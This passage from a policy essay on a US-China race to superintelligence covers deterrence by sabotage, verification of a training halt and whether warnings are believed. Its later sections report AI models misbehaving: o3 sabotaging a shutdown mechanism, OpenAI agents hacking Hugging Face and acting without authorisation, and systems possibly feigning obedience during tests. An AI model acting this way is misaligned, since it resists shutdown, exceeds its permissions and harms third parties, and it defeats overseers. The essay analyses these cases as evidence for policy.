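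Some arithmetic supports the worry about paranoia. If each side has a 1% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other is about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is about 51%. Fear of losing control would make each alarm more dangerous. Suppose that an attack always works and leaves the attacker 0.9 worse off on the scale of the first table. A state that sees no danger of losing control would attack only if it were more than 90% sure that its rival was about to build, but that threshold would fall to 10% for a state certain that control would fail.

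Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers and that MAIM reduces them. They argue that without agreed warnings and a graduated series of small responses, frightened states might go straight to war. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that states would stay calm without MAIM. It is less persuasive against Mazarr, who doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly enough to cause such a panic and thinks that making the threat official would add to the fear.

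Rehman and colleagues also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state no reason to stop. The state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. How far this is true depends on what the state thinks it would gain by succeeding. Suppose that it values a controlled superintelligence at 10, doom at −90 and a failed project at −1, and that its rival has stopped. The table shows how reliable sabotage must be to deter the state.

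| Chance of losing control, as the state sees it | Value of finishing the project | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
| 5% | 5 | 83% |
| 8% | 2 | 67% |
| 9% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 0 | None |

Rehman and colleagues are right that a government confident it can control advanced AI will go ahead unless sabotage almost always works. But less reliable sabotage is enough to stop a government that is already almost frightened enough to stop by itself. So unreliable sabotage could reinforce self-deterrence, but it's a poor substitute for it.

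Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined racer would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and that this would reveal its hostile intentions. They are right about the expense, but a state might protect its data centres without hostile intentions. Mazarr, for example, wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI infrastructure purely so that nobody is tempted to attack it, and Beijing could easily mistake that for preparation to race.

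Abecassis would apply the ban much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that concentrate them. Both are easier to see and disable than an algorithm. But the ban would block useful AI as well as dangerous AI, so governments would need to be more afraid before they accepted it.

### When risks pile up

The war games fit a formal result. In a RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

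Root then adds repeated play, the chance to strike first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues got a more hopeful result from their repeated game, so repetition evidently doesn't produce restraint by itself.

The final version includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to more actors. These dangers could create the conditions for the two rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation. To illustrate with an invented number, suppose every country or group with AGI has a 1% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe.

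| Number with AGI | Chance of catastrophe within 10 years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 63% |

Even if two rivals refuse to give up their own AGI, both would gain a great deal by keeping it from three others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rested on a similar interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept their own weapons while working to stop other countries from getting any. The 1% includes both misuse and loss of control, so the rivals don't need to agree on which they fear.

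The same illustration leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe from the two rivals themselves. Nonproliferation alone would do nothing about that.

### Keeping chips and models from terrorists

Computing power is the easiest part of AI to track because it depends on chips, which have to be manufactured and shipped, while data and algorithms can be copied. A government could record every advanced chip as it left the factory, check periodically that it was where its owner claimed, and investigate when chips went missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) examines three tasks: locating chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and checking that the results of safety tests are genuine.

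Tracking chips does not protect a model that already exists. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files that a thief could copy, so laboratories have to guard those as well. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax".

Every major state has an interest in both measures. A terrorist group with a large data centre or a stolen frontier model could attack any of them, and taking either away would not shift the balance between the United States and China. Even a leader who was certain his own engineers could control a superintelligence would not want to hand one to a group like Aum Shinrikyo. The policy would also cost chipmakers little in lost sales, since no terrorist group is a major customer for advanced chips.

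Better security conflicts somewhat with MAIM, however, because it keeps out a rival government's spies as well as terrorists, and MAIM relies on those spies for early warning. Official inspections could replace some of the spying, but only if the rivals agreed to them.

Major powers are harder to restrict, because they would lose something valuable and could retaliate, as China threatened to do over the American chip rule. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need international cooperation if strict export controls and very strong security preserved its lead. But this approach would not stop American companies from building something they could not control, and the export controls give China another reason to make its own chips.

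Some Americans distrust a joint slowdown for the opposite reason. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China is behind in both models and hardware, so its best move is to slow everyone else down while it speeds up. The analysis compares this strategy with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. Better verification would reduce the danger of cheating, but it would not remove the disagreement about where to stop. A freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling would let China catch up.

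### How to check that a rival has stopped

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work, governments that want to verify a halt need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AIs can do. Switching off large data centres would be the easiest halt to check, because they would then draw little power and give off little heat. But millions of people and businesses rely on AI, so governments would more probably ban the training of stronger models and let existing ones run. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were computing.

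In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate which agreements states could verify. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might also have to cover.

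| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

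A ban on training belongs in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues think that a few years of intense work could make such rules verifiable without exposing a country's secrets. The basic scheme has three stages:

1. As a data centre works, special hardware produces "cryptographic commitments". These are short strings of characters that fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The country under inspection later supplies the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The commitments prove that it is the original data.
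3. The other side's tests run on the data inside the neutral centre, and only the results come out.

The inspected country keeps its models secret, and the inspectors keep their tests secret so that nobody can train a model just to pass them.

Some of the technology for AI verification already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined ran code on private data. All three could inspect the code, without any of them having to reveal the data. The demonstration used a family of technologies that includes confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's newest chips. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to resist a great power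 determined to break it.

Stronger verification tools will take longer. Adding new verification features to AI chips would take several years and might require help from Nvidia and Huawei. Rivals would also have trouble proving that the features had no hidden purpose. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices that record the traffic between chips. Engineers might build these within months, although nobody knows what it would cost to install them everywhere.

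Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot taps the network and repeats computations to check them. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI verification, and Amodo's single rack is far smaller than a whole country's data centres.

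Every method of verifying an AI agreement has weaknesses, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges more than 20 methods into six layers. One layer, for example, uses sensors on the chips to account for their work. If each layer had only a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss a violation less than 2% of the time. But a secret data centre could escape several layers at once, so the failures would not be independent. Satellite images, electricity records and spies therefore remain important for finding such sites.

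Hiding a project also gets easier as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system fell by half every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need only about 3,000 in five years. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and perhaps for gaming chips, since the best of them are nearly as capable as AI chips.

Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, so the full system might come too late. Governments that wanted to stop sooner would have to start with cruder methods, such as counting chips, shutting down the largest sites and posting human inspectors. Harack and colleagues think states could arrange personnel-based checks comparatively quickly, but would not base an agreement on those checks alone.

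### Preparing for AGI without stopping it

Other strategists doubt that states can or should stop. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether a fast race is bad. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race could make states safer by shortening that period. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

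Kreps's argument depends on AGI remaining under control when it arrives. If developers might lose control of it, reaching AGI sooner only replaces their uncertainty about the rival with uncertainty about the AGI. The argument also depends on racers being open with each other, but fierce competition gives them reasons to be secretive.

In the same collection, James Fearon questions the first step of MAIM. He doubts that AGI could find and destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal in a single strike, or provide a perfect defence against one. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around and keep critical systems off networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could tolerate a rival's superintelligence as long as the rival controlled it. The main reasons to stop the rival would then be the risk of it losing control and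 the help AGI might give terrorists. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still start a war.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control works badly for AI, because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspecting one exposes the secrets of the other. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to keep access to lucrative markets. This could reduce suspicion between armies, but it is poorly suited to preventing loss of control, since a superintelligence could escape from a civilian laboratory as easily as from a military one.

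Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would make it less likely to suffer a disaster, however the technology developed, and less tempted to start a war out of panic. Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar and includes a promise by both powers not to attack each other's AI projects.

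These strategies are attractive because a country can begin them alone and benefit even if superintelligence never arrives. They would also help against smaller accidents, such as an escaped agent that attacks hospitals or banks. They would help much less against an uncontrollable superintelligence, which a state probably could not survive. Dispersing, duplicating and protecting a country's AI industry would make it harder for an enemy to switch off, but could also make it harder for the country's own government to switch off in an emergency.

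### What depends on a shared belief

| Measure | Who has to think that control would probably fail? | What else could motivate it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips and model weights from terrorists | Nobody | Fear of misuse |
| Denying chips to a rival | Nobody | A wish to stay ahead |
| Making society and the AI industry more resilient | Nobody | Fear of attack |
| Threatening to sabotage a rival | Nobody, but a frightened rival is easier to deter | Fear that the rival will win |
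| A halt with reliable inspections and penalties | Not necessarily anyone | A wish to avoid a costly race |
| A halt with weak inspections | Both sides | Little else |

Only the last measure clearly needs a shared belief that control would fail, and even then the two sides may not have to think failure is likely. In the first table, a 10% chance of failure is enough to remove any gain from building. Each side must also know that the other shares its fear, because a state that sees the danger can still abandon restraint if it is suspicious of the other, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

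Two governments with no fear of losing control could still agree to a halt to avoid the expense and danger of a race. But each would be tempted to cheat, and the penalties would have to work almost every time, just as sabotage must succeed 91% of the time to deter a confident state. If both governments put the chance of losing control above 10%, neither would want to cheat, and inspections would only have to reassure them. Reliable verification can make up for a lack of shared fear, but states cannot yet verify what runs in each other's data centres, so a halt that began now would have to depend mainly on that fear.

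## What makes a warning believable, and can it backfire?

Until inspectors can verify a halt, it depends on each side believing that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. But most of the people who know the technology best work for companies that would gain if their rivals stopped, so listeners have good reason to doubt their warnings. Even a warning that people believe can backfire if it mainly teaches them how powerful superintelligence would be.

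### Warnings that cost nothing

A company that believes nobody will be able to control superintelligence has a reason to say so, but so does a struggling company that doesn't believe it and wants the leaders to wait. Suppose a slowdown by its rivals would be worth $10 billion to the struggling company, and a warning has a 10% chance of causing one. A false warning is then worth $1 billion on average, so listeners learn little from a warning that costs the speaker much less than that.

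Critics often accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to suit an established firm. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an October 2025 essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

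Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The accusation fits this case badly. California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That includes Anthropic and excludes nearly all start-ups. But large companies sometimes benefit from rules they can afford to follow, so the suspicion is reasonable in general, and an honest company has no easy way to dispel it. Trump made a cruder accusation in September 2026, when he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy".

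Countries suspect each other in much the same way. The National Institute for Public Policy's analysis describes a joint slowdown as a chance for China to catch up, and some Soviet officials may have thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. It is harder to find a government publicly dismissing another's warning about superintelligence as a ploy, perhaps because neither the US nor China has publicly asked the other to stop building it.

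### What could make people believe it

A warning is more believable if the speaker gives something up. OpenAI's pauses in training were better evidence of fear than its executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because the pauses delayed its work. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on his employer. Individuals can make this kind of sacrifice without changing who wins the race, but a company that quit to prove its sincerity would leave the race to competitors who doubt the danger. This gives companies a respectable reason to make smaller sacrifices, whether they are sincere or bluffing.

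Scientists from rival countries can also investigate the danger together. A Chinese official has less reason to suspect an American trick if Chinese researchers helped run the tests. In March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing and agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But they agreed on a rule and did not jointly find that control would fail, and companies in both countries have since worked openly towards AI that improves itself. Even when American and Soviet scientists agreed that nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, neither government gave up its arsenal.

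A warning requires less trust when it rests on a demonstration that others can repeat. Schlatter and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs, despite being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. A sceptic with access to the model could rerun the test. Such experiments show that today's systems sometimes disobey, but they can't show that a superintelligence will always escape control, because that depends on methods nobody has tried yet.

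A public accident is the hardest kind of warning to dismiss as salesmanship, because it embarrasses the company responsible.

### OpenAI's accidents as a test

By mid-October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents doing things it had not authorised. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that most had happened in May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of such activity by 26 September.

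The attack was unusually well documented. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). But OpenAI's openness was not entirely voluntary. After a news report exposed a case it had not published, the company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). In September it issued its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A week later, outside researchers revealed further cases (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

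OpenAI's own staff had underestimated the early signs. A monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity in late June, but they decided the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Another team had seen agents breaking similar rules a month earlier.

People drew different lessons from the attack when it became public. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, found that the agents had cooperated on a far larger scale than expected. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Muncaster (2026) reported for Infosecurity Magazine that OpenAI also called it a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend.

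Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, disagreed that the AI had run amok. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that it had done what it was asked to do, but by cheating. The programmer Simon Willison argued in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that the attack showed how unequal access to the best models makes it harder to secure software.

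Woodward and Cotra could both be right about the facts. An AI that breaks into another company to finish its task is temporarily outside its builders' control, even if it never rebels. The two disagree about how worrying that is, and the accident alone cannot resolve their disagreement because nobody knows whether the same behavior would become more dangerous in a much more capable system.

The clearest changes were in how OpenAI runs its tests. Forlini reports that the company stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that work. The attack may also have encouraged company heads to call for a slowdown in September, although several had been worried for years. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has limited the speed of development since. The damage was modest, so leaders could treat the attack as a security failure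 at one company. A worse accident would probably persuade more of them, but it could also leave them less time to respond.

### What Americans believe

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before they heard of the attack. In February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*). In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said so. In October, after months of headlines about rogue agents, 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

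These polls used different wording, and Pew counted 16% who were not sure. Leaving them out raises Pew's 63% to 75%, so the figures give no sign that the incidents convinced more people that AI was moving too fast. The incidents may have increased concern among people who were already worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in September.

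Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that recruited people at random and finds a mostly negative view of AI in all of them. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one in 2021 and is now more than five to one.

Many Americans also fear that future AI could threaten human survival. In September 2026, 38% were very concerned about this and 35% were somewhat concerned, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people can be concerned about extinction without expecting it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Of all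 those surveyed, 25% thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

Americans worry even more about other dangers from AI. Quinnipiac found that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found that voters, when asked to choose, leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control. These fears can support regulation, but they are no reason to think superintelligence would be useless to its builder. A voter who mainly fears misuse might even want the United States to build it first.

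### Does public fear reach leaders?

Public opinion gives an American president little reason to race. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The October poll also found that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

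Trump could still resist calls for a slowdown without much political damage, because few voters rank AI among their top issues. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Few Americans think either party handles AI better. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, sees this as an opportunity for whichever party can convince the public that it has the right approach. Some politicians appear to agree, judging by the bills now before Congress.

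That opportunity could shrink if the warning starts to sound partisan. The share of liberals who worry that AI might end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A Republican president will find a warning easier to dismiss if it comes mostly from his opponents. The divide is still small on Pew's broader question, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI.

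Fear of losing control is also among the most common concerns in a poll of countries including Germany, India and Nigeria (GZERO Media, 2026). Public fear affects China's leaders less directly, since they do not face competitive elections.

### Giving dangerous people ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that a warning alerts dangerous people to an option they had overlooked. This can happen. In his memo, Zawahiri credited al-Qaeda's enemies with drawing its attention to biological weapons.

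Another general warning about superintelligence probably adds little to this risk, because the leading companies already advertise their plans to build it. Details are more dangerous. An explanation of how an AI got past its restrictions could help someone repeat it, and a list of badly protected laboratories would help thieves.

It would be safer to announce that a failure happened and how serious it was, but share the method only with people who can fix the problem. But this makes the warning less believable, because outsiders cannot repeat a demonstration if its method is secret. Letting an independent evaluator such as METR see the evidence is a reasonable compromise if both rivals trust the evaluator, though Beijing may not trust an American one.

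### Warnings that recruit racers

A warning can also backfire by making advanced AI seem more valuable. Several founders of AI companies started them because they feared what others would do with the technology. O'Shaughnessy (2023) notes in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that Anthropic employees had compared themselves to Robert Oppenheimer, and that OpenAI advertised "power beyond any technology yet created". An official who hears such language may conclude that his country needs its own Manhattan Project.

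The simple race model shows how this could happen. Suppose a leader at first values winning at 1 and doom at −9, sees a 5% chance of losing control, and trusts his rival not to race.

| What the leader believes | Value of winning | Chance of losing control | Value of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| After a warning about danger alone | 1 | 15% | −0.5 |
| After a warning about danger and power | 3 | 15% | 1.2 |
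| After a warning that nobody will command it | 3 | 100% | −9 |

The warning in the third row triples the leader's estimate of the danger, but it also triples his estimate of the prize, so he is keener to build than before. Listeners can believe in the prize without believing in the danger, though Katzke and Futerman would object that a bigger prize brings a bigger danger. For example, a general may believe that superintelligence would win any war and assume that his engineers will find a way to control it.

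The last row suggests that a warning should stress that the winner of the race will not control the AI. A leader who believes this has no reason to want the prize, however large. But this is also the hardest claim to prove, and a leader who accepts only part of it may end up closer to the situation in the third row.

### What experiments have tested

The best test would be to show randomly chosen people one message or the other and then ask whether their country should race. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did something similar in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and others read that an AI arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The messages barely changed support for military AI or for cooperation with China.

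In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, so messages can change beliefs about the danger even if they do not change views about racing.

Neither study compared a message that AI will be powerful with a message that nobody will control it. So only reasoning and the histories of a few companies support the idea that the first message draws states and groups into the race and the second does not.

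Other research is less direct. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed one audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, so it can't show which argument worked. It notes that comparatively little work has examined how arguments about AI existential risk change people's minds. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that people who fear AI becoming uncontrollable tend to worry that regulation is inadequate, but either belief could lead to the other.

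The wording of a question may matter less than campaigners hope. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI causing the end of the human race, and 46% were concerned. An earlier question in the survey had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened people, but a second poll with important changes to the wording produced much the same result.

All these studies measure what ordinary people think. A few hundred officials and executives will make most of the decisions about superintelligence, and they know more about AI, have more to gain from it and hear more competing advice.

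### The case against raising the alarm

O'Shaughnessy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2023, argued that talk of superintelligence was misdirecting policy. He gave three reasons:

- It takes time and political effort away from the harm that AI already does. That year's voluntary commitments between the White House and AI companies applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they asked little of the products already on sale.
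- It can justify policies with high costs, such as harsher restrictions on China's access to chips, or licences for training that small companies would struggle to obtain.
- It turns AI into a matter of national security. Governments then make decisions in closed meetings, without the civil rights groups and poorer countries that know most about its everyday effects.

His doubts about the technology have not held up well. He thought progress from more data and computing power might soon stall, and he credited AI's scientific discoveries mainly to the people using it. AI agents now write most of Anthropic's code and have broken out of their developers' tests.

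His worries about policy do not depend on that forecast. The worry about chips is particularly relevant to racing, because a government that thinks superintelligence is close may try to hold its rival back, which gives the rival more reason to hurry. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits this pattern, though an ordinary wish to stay ahead is enough to explain it.

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's immediate harms. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about those harms. But legislatures have limited time and may have to choose between risks even if the public can worry about both. The question was still open in September 2026, when Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) asked whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats. Some measures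 address both, such as outside testing of models, which can uncover discrimination against job applicants as well as attempts to evade shutdown.

### The temptation to exaggerate

In the simple race model, when a rival is going to build anyway, building is an advantage unless failure is certain. Someone who wants to stop a race already under way is therefore tempted to claim that control is impossible, even if the evidence shows only that nobody knows how to achieve it.

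The claim that advanced AI is impossible to control loses credibility as soon as a powerful system appears to be under control. Even one year of good behavior looks like a refutation, and leaders may stop listening to the expert's other warnings too. The same year would be consistent with a warning that put the risk at 20%, since that estimate implies good behavior four times out of five. OpenAI gave its critics an early example of a warning that seemed overstated in 2019, when it held back its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse, then released it in full about nine months later without any obvious disaster.

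Good behaviour can also mislead, because a system that recognises tests might appear obedient until it is capable enough to resist. Anyone who warns about this needs to say beforehand what would count as real control, such as being able to correct or stop the system even when it has a reason to resist. Otherwise the warning will sound like an excuse when the system behaves well.

An exaggerated warning works best on people who cannot check it, and few of those people could build a superintelligence. Engineers at rival laboratories will be able to check claims about AI, as Soviet experts could check Nixon's claims about biological weapons.
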